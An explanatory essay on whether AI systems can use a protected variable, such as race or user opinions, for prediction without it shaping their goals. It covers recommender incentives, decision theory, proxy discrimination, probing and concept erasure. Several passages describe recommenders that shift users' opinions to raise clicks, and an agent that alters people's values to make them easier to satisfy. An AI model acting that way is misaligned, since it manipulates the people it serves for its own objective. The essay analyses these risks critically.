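# Can an AI Use Information to Predict Without Letting It Steer Its Goals?

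## The question and the ideas needed to state it

A weather forecaster who expects rain takes an umbrella to work. Her belief about the rain changes what she does, but she doesn't want rain or take the umbrella to cause it. People who design AI systems often hope for something similar, that a system will use a fact to predict without the fact shaping its goals. For instance, a bank's credit model may pick up a good deal about applicants' race from the data, but the bank wants race to play no part in who gets a loan. Race is then the protected variable, which the system may use for forecasting but which its designers intend to keep out of what it optimizes.

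The umbrella case looks easy because nobody can change the weather. A recommender system, the software that picks which posts a social media user sees, can influence what it has to predict. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes one whose task is to choose posts that optimize clicks. Its designers want it to suit each user's interests, and do not want it to use polarizing posts to make the user click more predictably. To choose well, the system has to predict the user's opinions, because they affect clicks. But posts also affect opinions, and some opinions lead to more clicks than others. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) suggests two reasons for this: a platform may have more content for some tastes, and people with strong preferences may engage more than people with neutral ones.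 So a recommender could use the same knowledge to serve a user's opinions or to get more clicks by changing them.

### Agents, models and causes

Loosely, an agent is a system that acts toward a goal. *Discovering Agents* (2022) defines it more precisely as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A recommender that learns from clicks meets this definition because it would learn to show different posts if different posts drew the clicks. A rock blocking a stream does not, because it would stay there whatever effect blocking the water had.

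The policy is the rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. "Take the umbrella if the chance of rain is above one half" is a policy, and so is a rule that chooses the next post from a user's reading history. The objective is the quantity that an agent, or the training process that shapes it, is selected to make large. Clicks are an objective and also a proxy, a variable that carries information about another and can stand in for it. Designers who optimize a proxy may get something other than what they hoped for. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study of 715 users of X (formerly Twitter), whose feed treats engagement as a sign of interest. The algorithmic feed was more likely to show posts that conflicted with a user's stated values than posts that matched them, apparently because people engage with what angers them.

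A world model is the part of an agent, explicit or implicit, that predicts what will happen, including what follows from its actions. The recommender's estimate of how a user will react to a post belongs to its world model. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), people apply the term variously to learned simulators and video generators, and one can even view a policy as containing a world model implicitly. *General agents contain world models* (2025) supports this last view by proving that any agent that does well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. It also gives an algorithm that extracts the model from the policy alone. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part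 of their environment and to agents that randomize, though randomizing agents yield a poorer estimate. The theorem does not cover narrow systems with one kind of task, but it rules out building a capable general agent that does not predict.

Two further ideas are easy to confuse. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable tells about another:

I(X;Y) = Σ P(x,y) · log₂ [ P(x,y) / (P(x)P(y)) ]

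It is zero when the variables are independent, and it is symmetric. A causal graph, by contrast, shows direction, with variables as nodes and direct effects as arrows. In the recommender's graph, arrows run from posts to opinions, from opinions to clicks, and directly from posts to clicks. An intervention, written do(X = x), sets the variable X to the value x, cutting it off from its usual causes and leaving the other mechanisms unchanged.

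Suppose that it rains on 60% of days and that a forecaster who is never wrong carries her umbrella on exactly those days. Umbrella and rain then share about 0.97 bits of information, which is all the uncertainty there was about the rain, so a neighbour who sees the umbrella can be certain that it will rain. If we instead make her carry an umbrella every day, the chance of rain stays at 60%. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, state the general rule that information can flow in both directions over a causal relationship, while influence flows only forward. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the corresponding mistake with a person who tries to make it rain by carrying an umbrella.

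Finally, optimization pressure is how hard a process selects for high scores on its objective. In the simplest model, which Demski and Garrabrant call arg max, optimization takes a function from actions to rewards and returns the action with the highest reward. Picking the better of two posts applies little pressure, while searching millions of possible sequences of posts for the one that earns the most clicks applies a lot. The larger search may find sequences quite unlike anything the designers had in mind when they decided that clicks were a fair measure. A weak search may show no sign of this problem, so we need to ask whether any proposal for keeping a protected variable out of an agent's aims still works when the agent gets better at optimizing.

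### Beliefs and values in one formula

Decision theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes it, is as much a theory of beliefs and desires as of choice. Its standard formula gives each a place of its own. The expected utility of an action a is

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome given the action, and U(o) is how good the outcome is. The rational agent takes the action with the highest total.

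The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* applies the formula to a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The probability of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but carrying an umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet has a utility of 0, and staying dry without an umbrella has a utility of 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whether or not it rains, while leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes it. If the probability of rain falls to 0.4, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 6, so the walker leaves it. The utilities are the same in both cases, so the walker's choice changes only because P does.

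The choice can also change when the belief stays fixed and only the values change. If the probability of rain is still 0.6 but the three outcomes are worth 4, 2 and 8, leaving the umbrella has an expected value of 4.4, against 4 for taking it. The walker then leaves it at home, although the outcomes still rank in the same order. Beliefs and values can therefore vary independently in the calculation, but a neighbour who sees the walker set out without an umbrella cannot tell which of the two has changed.

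A deployed recommender has a similar structure. X published the code for its feed in 2023, and *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes how the feed ranks posts. A neural network takes in several thousand features of the user, the author, the post and past engagement, and predicts the probability of each reaction. A separate layer multiplies each probability by a weight, such as 13.5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like, and adds up the results. Li and Gao call the predictions a forecasting task and the weights a judgment made by the platform, so the predictions correspond to P and the weights to U.

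In the weights it published in August 2026, X cut the weight on a reply to 5.0. If one post has a 2% chance of a reply and a 10% chance of a like, and another has chances of 0.5% and 30%, their scores under the old weight are 0.32 and about 0.22. Under the new weight, with the weight on likes held fixed, their scores are 0.15 and about 0.18, so the second post now ranks higher even though the forecasts are the same.

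None of the weights that Li and Gao list attaches to a user's opinions. It would be natural to conclude that opinions affect the forecasts and stay out of the aims. The trouble is that P(o | a) covers every route by which an action can lead to an outcome, including routes that run through the protected variable. Some made-up numbers show how little it takes. A user with mild opinions clicks a calm post with probability 0.5 and an inflammatory one with probability 0.4, so on any single day the calm post wins. An inflammatory post, however, has an even chance of hardening the user's opinions by tomorrow, and a user with hardened opinions clicks inflammatory posts with probability 0.9. Two calm posts over two days earn 1.0 expected clicks. An inflammatory post today, followed by whatever suits the user tomorrow, earns

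0.4 + (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 1.1

If opinions could not harden, the same plan would score 0.9 and lose the comparison. Its whole advantage comes from the change of opinion, even though U counts only clicks. Carroll and colleagues make the more general point that a system that completely overwrote a user's preferences would still score well on engagement measures, as long as the user stayed engaged.

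The walker with the umbrella would gain from controlling the weather, just as the recommender would gain from controlling its users' opinions. A guaranteed dry day is worth 10 to her, and the best she can do at present is 5. Textbook expected utility theory rules out such control by defining "states" as things outside the decision-maker's control. The weather fits this definition, but the opinions of people who read the feed every day don't, because the recommender can influence them.

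### Four meanings of steering

To say that a variable steers an agent can mean at least four things.

1. The decision depends on the variable. Change the variable, and the agent does something else. Call this dependence.
2. The agent acts to change the variable as a means, because the change raises its score on something else. This is instrumental control.
3. The agent values the variable for itself: the variable appears in U. This is intrinsic value.
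4. The training signal depends on the variable, so that the variable helps to determine which policy the agent ends up with. This is training influence.

Everyday talk of a system being "driven by" users' opinions runs these together. Very simple recommenders can pull them apart.

Like the umbrella example, a hand-written rule can involve dependence alone. Suppose the rule shows each user posts from the side they ticked in a sign-up survey. A different tick brings different posts, but the rule has no objective or training, and nothing in it is designed to target anyone's opinions.

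Instrumental control can occur without dependence. For example, a planner might send the same inflammatory post to every user because a fixed model of the audience predicts that hardened opinions will bring clicks later. The planner never observes an individual user's opinions, and it would send the same post if that user's starting opinions were different. But it still changes opinions to get clicks, and hiding each user's opinions from it would not prevent this.

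A system places intrinsic value on users' opinions if its objective rewards the opinions themselves, for example if the platform's owner awards it a point for every user who favours some policy. This value has no effect if the system controls only the size of the type, which doesn't change opinions, but if it also chooses the posts, it will push opinions even when this reduces clicks. The click-maximizer in the two-day example, by contrast, would have no reason to influence opinions once they stopped affecting clicks. The distinction also matters for systems meant to serve people. Demski and Garrabrant worry that an agent built to satisfy human values might change those values into ones that are easier to satisfy, for example with a drug that makes people care only about the drug. The agent could do this just to make its job easier, without valuing the new preferences for themselves.

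Training influence can remain when the other three are absent. If a platform fits a ranking to last year's clicks, freezes it, and shows every user the same list, last year's opinions affect the list through those clicks, but a change in anyone's opinion today does not. Most real recommenders keep learning, which can make the effect large and unplanned. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomized field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote social good. The campaign changed what users did, the recommender learned from the changed behaviour and reallocated the feed among categories of content, and engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. The evidence on exposure, timing and categories suggests that the recommender's adaptation contributed to this, not only persuasion or novelty. It gives no reason to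 think that the recommender had a goal of promoting the campaign's message.

It is much harder to tell which of these is at work on a live platform. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current political news 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but had no detectable effect on partisanship. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, apparently in part because users kept following the activist accounts they had found through it.

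This is good evidence that a feed can change opinions, but no evidence that the feed changed them in order to gain engagement. The shift may have been a side effect of ranking posts by predicted reactions, and Everitt and colleagues deliberately exclude side effects from their formal definition of an incentive to control a variable. Even the platform's own logs might not be enough to tell which it was. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that when a recommender keeps learning, it is hard to tell whether the system has learned more about its users, the users themselves have changed, or the system has trained them into habits that raise its score.

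Designers also differ in what they want to block. The bank objects to dependence itself, because race should make no difference to the loan. The recommender's designers want the feed to depend on its users' interests, since it would be useless otherwise, but they object to instrumental control. Dependence is harder to block, because if a variable changes the forecast and the forecast changes the choice, then the choice depends on the variable. A designer can prevent this only by keeping the forecast from affecting the choice, or by letting only a restricted form of the forecast affect it. Noninterference, a strict standard from computer security, requires that changing a secret input change nothing an outside observer can see.

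Let X be a protected variable that remains available to the agent for prediction. The question is which of dependence, instrumental control, intrinsic value and training influence a designer can block, and whether the block holds as optimization pressure grows.

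## Withholding the variable from the agent

The most direct way to keep a protected variable out of a system's decisions is to leave it out of the system's inputs. A bank that doesn't want race to affect its loans can delete the race column before it trains its credit model. Computer scientists call this fairness through unawareness. Let X be the protected variable, W everything else the bank records about an applicant, and Y the outcome it wants to forecast, such as default. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, defines an unaware predictor as a function of W alone.

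Deleting the column for X does not delete the information about X. If X is race, for example, addresses, surnames and shopping habits remain in W, and a model can infer a good deal about race from them. The argument for withholding X is that a system cannot use information it is not given, which is true, but the other inputs can still carry information about X. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a set of course notes for Stanford's MSE 125, calls this argument the folk theory of fair machine learning.

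Lenders relied on this fact long before they used machine learning. In redlining, a lender refuses or limits services to particular neighbourhoods, generally because the residents are poor or people of colour. The loan officer never has to ask about an applicant's race. The policy can discriminate against a group that isn't a majority of the neighbourhood. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of a city and 30% of one district. A bank that refuses everyone in the district turns away mostly members of the majority, but a member of the minority is almost four times as likely as a member of the majority to live there.

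Computer scientists took up the problem in 2008, when Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini published *Discrimination-aware Data Mining*, a paper on finding discrimination in the if-then rules that programs extract from data. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) describe redlining as a well-known case of a wider problem, redundant encoding, in which other variables carry the same information as the deleted one. They cite a small study of Facebook users that predicted whether a man was interested in men from the sexual preferences of his male friends. The prediction could still be made if he removed the answer from his own profile, because he would have the same friends. Dwork and colleagues add that an encoding can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody knows it exists.

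By 2016 the objection was standard. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) cites Pedreschi and co-authors and dismisses unawareness in one sentence, as ineffective because of redundant encodings. It instead proposes a criterion requiring, for example, that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one in every group. A bank can't check this without knowing each person's group, which is the variable that unawareness removes.

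### How weak proxies add up

A designer who knows about redlining might delete addresses as well. This helps if a few strong proxies carry most of the information, but many weak ones can do the same job. Suppose that X divides a population into two equal groups, and that each of 25 features matches X for 60% of people. One such feature shares only about 0.03 bits of information with X, out of a possible 1 bit. Suppose also that the features are conditionally independent, so that within either group, knowing one of them tells us nothing about the others. If we guess a person's group by majority vote, we are right whenever at least 13 features match:

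Σ C(25, k) · 0.6ᵏ · 0.4²⁵⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.85, summing from k = 13 to 25

With 101 features the vote is right about 98% of the time, because the expected number of matches grows in proportion to the number of features, while the random variation around it grows only with the square root of that number. The expected count is about one standard deviation above the halfway mark with 25 features and about two with 101. Deleting features has little effect. If the designer removes 10 of the 25, the vote still recovers X for 79% of people.

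Real features overlap, which weakens the effect. In the extreme case, 25 copies of the same feature would be no better than one. But real systems may also have thousands of features. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness, gives the example of a browsing history. Visiting pinterest.com was slightly correlated with being female in the United States. The correlation was too weak to identify anyone's gender from that visit alone, but a browsing history contains many visits that are each weakly correlated with gender. The chapter concludes that when there are many features, a model trained without the protected variable will generally learn an encoding of it from the others and compute essentially the same function.

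Removing proxies one by one can increase discrimination. *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) describes a simulation with three features, two of which are proxies for group membership. A model trained on all three scored 14.0% on a measure of discrimination. A model retrained without one of the proxies scored 24.8%, because the two features had jointly acted as a proxy.

### How a proxy absorbs the effect of the deleted variable

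A learner doesn't have to be looking for race to find these encodings. Suppose that the true relationship is Y = a + βX + γW + noise, where W is now a single feature, and that we fit a line to Y using W alone. The coefficient on W comes out as

γ + βδ, where δ = Cov(W, X) / Var(W)

Here γ is the effect of W with X held fixed, and δ is the average change in X per unit change in W. The extra term βδ, which econometricians call omitted-variable bias, is the part of X's effect that is included in W's coefficient.

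A hypothetical bank lends in two neighbourhoods of equal size, North and South. Group B makes up 20% of North and 80% of South, and everyone else belongs to group A. The default rate is 5% for group A in North. Living in South adds 2 percentage points, and belonging to group B adds 10, perhaps because employers pay its members less. If the bank refits its model without the group column, the coefficient on living in South becomes 2 + 10 × 0.6 = 8 points, where 0.6 is the difference in group B's share between the neighbourhoods. The model forecasts a default rate of 7% in North and 15% in South. A member of group A who lives in South gets a forecast of 15%, although the true rate for people like her is 7%.

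*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) describes a test based on this effect. An auditor trains one model with X and another without it, then compares how much each relies on the suspected proxy. In the bank's case, the weight on living in South falls from 8 points to 2 when the model has the group column, so 6 of the 8 points came from using South as a proxy for group membership.

The forecasts of 7% and 15% are also the most accurate possible from the address alone, so a better learner or more data will bring the model closer to them. More optimization therefore makes unawareness less effective. Prince and Schwarcz (*Iowa Law Review*, vol. 105) expect proxy discrimination to become a more fundamental problem for anti-discrimination law as AI improves and data sets grow.

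### Race in medical images, gender in résumés

Medical images provide some of the strongest evidence that an encoding can be hard to remove. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, CT scans and mammograms, a task most radiologists had assumed to be almost impossible. They tested the networks on new patients, including some from data sets not used in training. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen member of a group higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans, and 0.81 on mammograms.

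The researchers then tried to find out which features the networks relied on, but their tests did not identify what a hospital would need to delete to withhold race from a diagnostic model. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65. Removing bone density information from chest X-rays left the AUC for Black patients at about 0.95. Shrinking the images to 160 by 160 pixels left it above 0.95, and even images of 4 by 4 pixels predicted race better than chance. In most cases, one ninth of an image worked almost as well as the whole.

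Other studies have found weaker signals. Gichoya and colleagues discuss one that reached an AUC of only 0.66 on X-rays of 1,296 patients, and they think the low score may be due to how its model was trained. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models predicted age and sex well from ultrasound videos of the heart, but predicted race less accurately and did not carry over well to another institution. The models seemed to infer race from other characteristics that differ between the groups. Even an indirect inference like this gives a model information that a designer may want to withhold. The amount of information seems to depend on the kind of data, but simple data can carry some too. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can learn a patient's race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

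Language models can draw the same kind of inference from ordinary text. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) took 100 résumés without names, written for real job advertisements in Singapore, and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of eight groups defined by ethnicity and gender. They left the qualifications unchanged. The models they tested identified ethnicity with F1 scores of at least 0.925 and gender with at least 0.911, where F1 combines two measures of accuracy and 1 is perfect. When they added the clues one kind at a time for one model, Gemini 3 Flash, its F1 score for gender rose from 0.47 with languages alone to 0.77 with activities added, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies, much as the calculation with 25 features would lead us to expect.

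The clues also affected how 18 models scored the résumés. In all four ethnic groups, résumés with male clues ranked higher on average than those with female clues. Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotyped clues, so their study shows that the models are vulnerable to them but does not estimate how often real employers' systems discriminate.

Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, found subtler traces of gender in résumés written by language models. They had the models write German résumés from 30 anonymous profiles, pairing each profile with 40 different names. Then they deleted the names, neutralized gendered job titles, and trained a simple classifier to guess whether the original name was male or female. It was right 82.5% of the time for résumés by GPT-4o-mini and 87.7% for those by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The best clue was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral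 word for a specialist, which the models used more often for women and which few designers would think to list as a proxy for gender. The same method guessed ethnicity hardly better than chance. Leininger and colleagues also point out that the presence of this information doesn't prove that an employer's system will use it to discriminate.

Chatbot users can reveal things about themselves in the same way. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) compared matched conversations with and without implicit demographic cues. They studied five models of a kind that often changes its recommendations in response to such cues, even when users never state their identity. A signal inside the models correlated with these changes at up to 0.87.

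### Averaging the variable out

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, offer a remedy that starts by putting the protected variable back. The bank includes X when it estimates the model, so that W doesn't absorb X's effect, and then averages over X when it makes decisions. Let μ(w, x) be the average outcome for people with features w in group x. The forecasts with X deleted and with X averaged out are then

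deleted: Σ μ(w, x) · P(x | w)

averaged out: Σ μ(w, x) · P*(x)

where both sums run over the groups. Insurance researchers use the same formulas, and *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) explains what separates them. The term P(x | w) is an inference about the applicant's group from the other features, and a model without X makes it implicitly. P*(x) is a fixed set of weights, such as each group's share of the population, so it is the same for every applicant.

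In the bank's case each group makes up half the population, and the forecasts are as follows.

| | Group A, X included | Group B, X included | X deleted | X averaged out | X and address deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 5% | 15% | 7% | 10% | 11% |
| South | 7% | 17% | 15% | 12% | 11% |

Averaging reduces the difference between the neighbourhoods from 8 points to 2, which is the effect of living in South within each group. If group membership is the only common cause of address and default, 10% and 12% are also the default rates we would see if we assigned people to neighbourhoods at random, which are the rates under the interventions do(W = North) and do(W = South).

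The method loses some accuracy, but less than a ban on both variables does. Its averaged forecasts are 3 points away from the true rate in each neighbourhood, while the flat 11% forecast under the ban is 4 points away. Pope and Sydnor make this comparison when they say that their method removes proxy effects and maintains accuracy relative to a ban on contentious variables.

After averaging, the mean forecast is still higher for group B (11.6%) than for group A (10.4%), because more members of group B live in South. Whether this is a fault depends on what the bank wanted. In *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) distinguish avoiding proxy discrimination from achieving equality between groups. They describe a model that is free of proxy discrimination but still raises a puzzle about the usual tests of group fairness.

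A more serious problem is that the bank can undo the averaging if it keeps optimizing. Doing so would improve its accuracy, since 15% of borrowers in South default and the averaged forecast is 12%. If the bank trains a second model to predict defaults from the averaged forecast and the address, that model will learn to add 3 points in South and subtract 3 in North. The separation holds only if nothing later in the process can learn from the same outcomes and proxies.

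### Using the variable only in training

Other methods use X in training for a different purpose, to make selection rates more equal across groups, but the model they produce takes only W as input. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, call these methods disparate learning processes and count Pedreschi and co-authors' approach as the earliest. They argue that such methods only formally satisfy a ban on using X.

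The argument is simplest when W encodes X perfectly, so that x = g(w) for some function g. Any rule f(w, x) that uses the protected variable can then be rewritten as f(w, g(w)), which makes the same decisions from w alone. An employer who wanted to discriminate could therefore do so with a model that never receives X. A developer could also improve the results by adding features that predict group membership but have nothing to do with the job.

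If the encoding is imperfect, the method treats people according to how typical of their group they look. Lipton and colleagues simulated an employer that had hired purely on experience. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women 5. They applied a method that pushes hiring rates towards equality without using gender as an input, and it nearly equalized the rates by favouring long hair. Several short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience were rejected when they would otherwise have been hired, and several less experienced long-haired men were hired instead.

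The same thing happened with about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science, to which the researchers had added artificial bias against women. The other features predicted gender only weakly (AUC 0.59). The method changed 43 decisions from admission to rejection, and five of those applicants were women whose other characteristics resembled the men's.

Lipton and colleagues also prove that a rule that openly uses group membership does at least as well. Suppose a university has decided what share of each group to admit. It makes the fewest mistakes if it ranks applicants within each group by their probability of success, given both w and x, and sets a separate cutoff for each group. Any other rule that admits the same shares must replace some of these applicants with others from the same group who are no more likely to succeed, so it cannot be more accurate. In the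 admissions data, separate cutoffs gave more equal admission rates than the blind method at the same accuracy.

For this reason they recommend that designers estimate probabilities as accurately as possible and bring in social values when they make the decision. This resembles the division between P and U in the expected utility formula. But their approach lets the decision depend on X, which works for an employer that wants equal hiring rates but not for a bank that wants race to make no difference to an individual's loan.

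Most of these criticisms don't apply to the averaging method, because it has a different purpose, but redundant encoding still undermines it. If only group B lived in South, the bank would have no data on members of group A there and could only guess what to average. The problem is worse with rich data such as chest X-rays. A flexible model that receives both the image and a race column can infer race from the image instead of using the column, in which case averaging over the column changes nothing. The method is most reliable when there are few features and both groups are well represented at every value of them.

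### When withholding is enough

Withholding X guarantees that two applicants with the same W get the same decision, whatever their race. This rules out an explicit rule against one group, and Kilbertus notes that people often credit it with avoiding disparate treatment, the American legal term for explicit or intentional discrimination. Unawareness is also very easy to check, according to Stanford MSE 125, because an auditor only has to read the list of features. But withholding X does not tell us what would have happened to an applicant who had belonged to another group all along, since much of W might then have been different. Counterfactual fairness, a causal criterion, addresses that question.

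The two formulas for the bank's forecasts show when withholding achieves more than this. If W is independent of X, then P(x | w) equals P(x), and deleting X gives the same forecast as averaging it out over the population. No amount of optimization changes this, because W contains no information about X. Withholding also works if μ(w, x) is the same for every group, because inferring X would then not improve the forecast. But this second condition depends on the forecast target, so it can fail if the designers choose a new one.

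A bank with a short application form might come close to meeting one of these conditions. A recommender that learns from users' reading histories will rarely meet either, because the histories reveal users' opinions, which help to predict clicks. Withholding the variable also doesn't prevent instrumental control, since the planner that sends every user the same inflammatory post does so without observing their opinions.

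Companies also have reason to leave the variable out, since data they never collect cannot leak and the law may forbid collecting it. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) cites European restrictions on gathering personal data that reveal ethnic origin or political opinions, and American rules that require lenders to be fair without collecting or using information about applicants' race. But critics object that leaving out a useful variable may make predictions worse for every group, as *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (2025) notes.

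When a lender doesn't record race, it is also harder to find out whether its loans are fair. Regulators may estimate applicants' race from proxies instead, but *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) shows that this can overstate or understate the difference in outcomes between groups. In a test on mortgage data, a common method overstated the difference when location was the only proxy. Where the law permits, designers can avoid this problem by withholding X from the model and giving it to the auditors.

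## Information a model contains and information it uses

After a bank deletes the race column from its data, a neural network can often still compute race from the other inputs. But a network can compute a variable without using it, so being able to decode a variable from the network's internal activity doesn't show that it affects the output. A designer who cannot keep a variable out of the network may still be able to keep it from affecting the output.

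A neural network turns its input into an output in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Suppose a tiny credit model has two activations just before its output. The first, h₁, is the applicant's income, and the second, h₂, is 1 for members of group B and 0 for everyone else. If the model's score is 3h₁ + 0h₂, anyone who inspects h₂ can tell whether the applicant is in group B, but changing h₂ doesn't affect the score. If further training changes the weight on h₂ from 0 to −2, the activations contain the same information as before, but being in group B now lowers an applicant's score by 2 points.

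### Probes and interventions

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a variable X from a network's activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. If the probe predicts X well on new examples, X is decodable. In the tiny credit model, though, a probe for group membership is perfectly accurate whether the second weight is 0 or −2.

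*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) cites two findings that support the same point about real networks. Hewitt and Liang (2019) showed that, under some conditions, a probe can beat chance even when the labels it predicts are noise. Ravichander and colleagues (2020) found that language models encode grammatical properties that their task does not require.

To find out whether a network uses a variable, researchers have to change the activations, run the rest of the network and see whether the output changes. Elazar and colleagues did this with BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. They deleted six grammatical properties from its activations, one at a time, with a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the property, removes the directions in the activations that the classifier relies on, and repeats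 this with new classifiers until the latest one does hardly better than always guessing the most common label. The researchers then passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer and measured how often it still predicted the right word.

Deleting anything from a network may damage it, so they also deleted the same number of randomly chosen directions for comparison. To check whether INLP had removed other information along with the property, they gave the correct labels back to the network, retrained its last layer, and tested whether its accuracy recovered. Results for four of the properties follow.

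| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Word accuracy before | After random deletion | After deleting the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 264 | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 11.4% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 7.1% |

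The probe for phrase starts was 26 points better than guessing, yet deleting that information from BERT didn't reduce the accuracy of its predictions. Deleting information about named entities, such as people and places, lowered it by 11 points, even though the probe for them was only 7 points better than guessing. Across all six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much BERT's predictions depended on it.

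The last row of the table is weaker evidence. INLP deleted 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations at each word, and deleting 738 random directions was nearly as harmful. When the researchers hid the words to be predicted, as in BERT's training, both kinds of deletion reduced accuracy from 57.0% to 4.7%. By the study's rule, this result is no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations.

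A model may also have used information that can be deleted without harm. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in an earlier layer and no longer needed them where the deletion took place. When the words were hidden, deleting phrase starts did lower BERT's score by 0.8 points.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated this kind of experiment with more precise methods of deletion. In two of its three cases, random deletion did more damage than INLP. This did not happen with either of the newer methods. The network also recovered better with the newer methods when the researchers gave the correct labels back. Elazar and colleagues' main point, that a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information, does not depend on INLP. But their estimates of how much BERT relies on each property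 are less reliable, because INLP itself may have caused some of the damage.

### What concept erasure guarantees

Deleting a variable in order to study a network is an experiment, but a designer could also do it permanently, so that later layers have nothing to use. Researchers call this concept erasure. One of the two newer methods, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), comes from Belrose and colleagues, who introduced it in *LEACE* (2023). It changes a list of activations h to

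r(h) = h − Σ^{1/2} P Σ^{+1/2} (h − μ)

where μ is the average of h, Σ is its covariance matrix, and the + marks a pseudo-inverse. Reading from the right, LEACE first subtracts the average and rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and equally variable. P then picks out the part that lies along the directions correlated with X. LEACE undoes the rescaling and subtracts that part from the original activations.

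Suppose two groups are the same size, the activations are already centred and rescaled, and the group averages are (0.3, 0.4) and (−0.3, −0.4). The groups differ along the direction (0.6, 0.8). A person with activations (1, 2) has a component of 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2 in that direction, so LEACE subtracts 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (−0.32, 0.24). Removing this component from everyone's activations moves both group averages to (0, 0). *MidSteer* (2026) proves that for activations standardized in this way, LEACE does the same thing as a common method of "steering" a network, removing a concept's direction from its activations.

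*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that with two groups, LEACE never has to delete more than one direction of the rescaled activations. INLP, by contrast, deleted 36 to remove phrase starts from BERT. Among methods of its type that achieve the same guarantee, LEACE also makes the smallest average squared change to the activations. Once fitted, it can be applied without knowing anyone's group. A variant, Oracle LEACE, makes a still smaller change by shifting each group's average to the common one, but it requires the value of X for every person it is applied to.

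The guarantee, called linear guardedness, is that no linear predictor of X can achieve a lower average loss than a predictor that ignores the activations and gives everyone the same score. It holds for every convex loss, including the squared error and log loss commonly used to train classifiers, if the two groups have the same average activations. Any linear score then has the same average in both groups. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss over varying scores within each group is at least as high as the loss at the average score, so giving everyone the average score is at least as good.

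A nonlinear classifier may still recover X. Suppose that after erasure an activation is 0 for everyone in group A, and 1 or −1 with equal probability for everyone in group B. Both groups average 0, so the guarantee holds, but the absolute value of the activation identifies the group perfectly. The next layer of an ordinary network can compute an absolute value with two units.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* adds that even a linear score may still rank members of one group above members of the other. For example, suppose 90% of group A score 1 and the rest score −9, while 90% of group B score −1 and the rest score 9. Both groups average 0, but a random member of A outscores a random member of B 81% of the time, and a cutoff at 0 puts 90% of people in the right group. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the error rate of a cutoff is not a convex loss.

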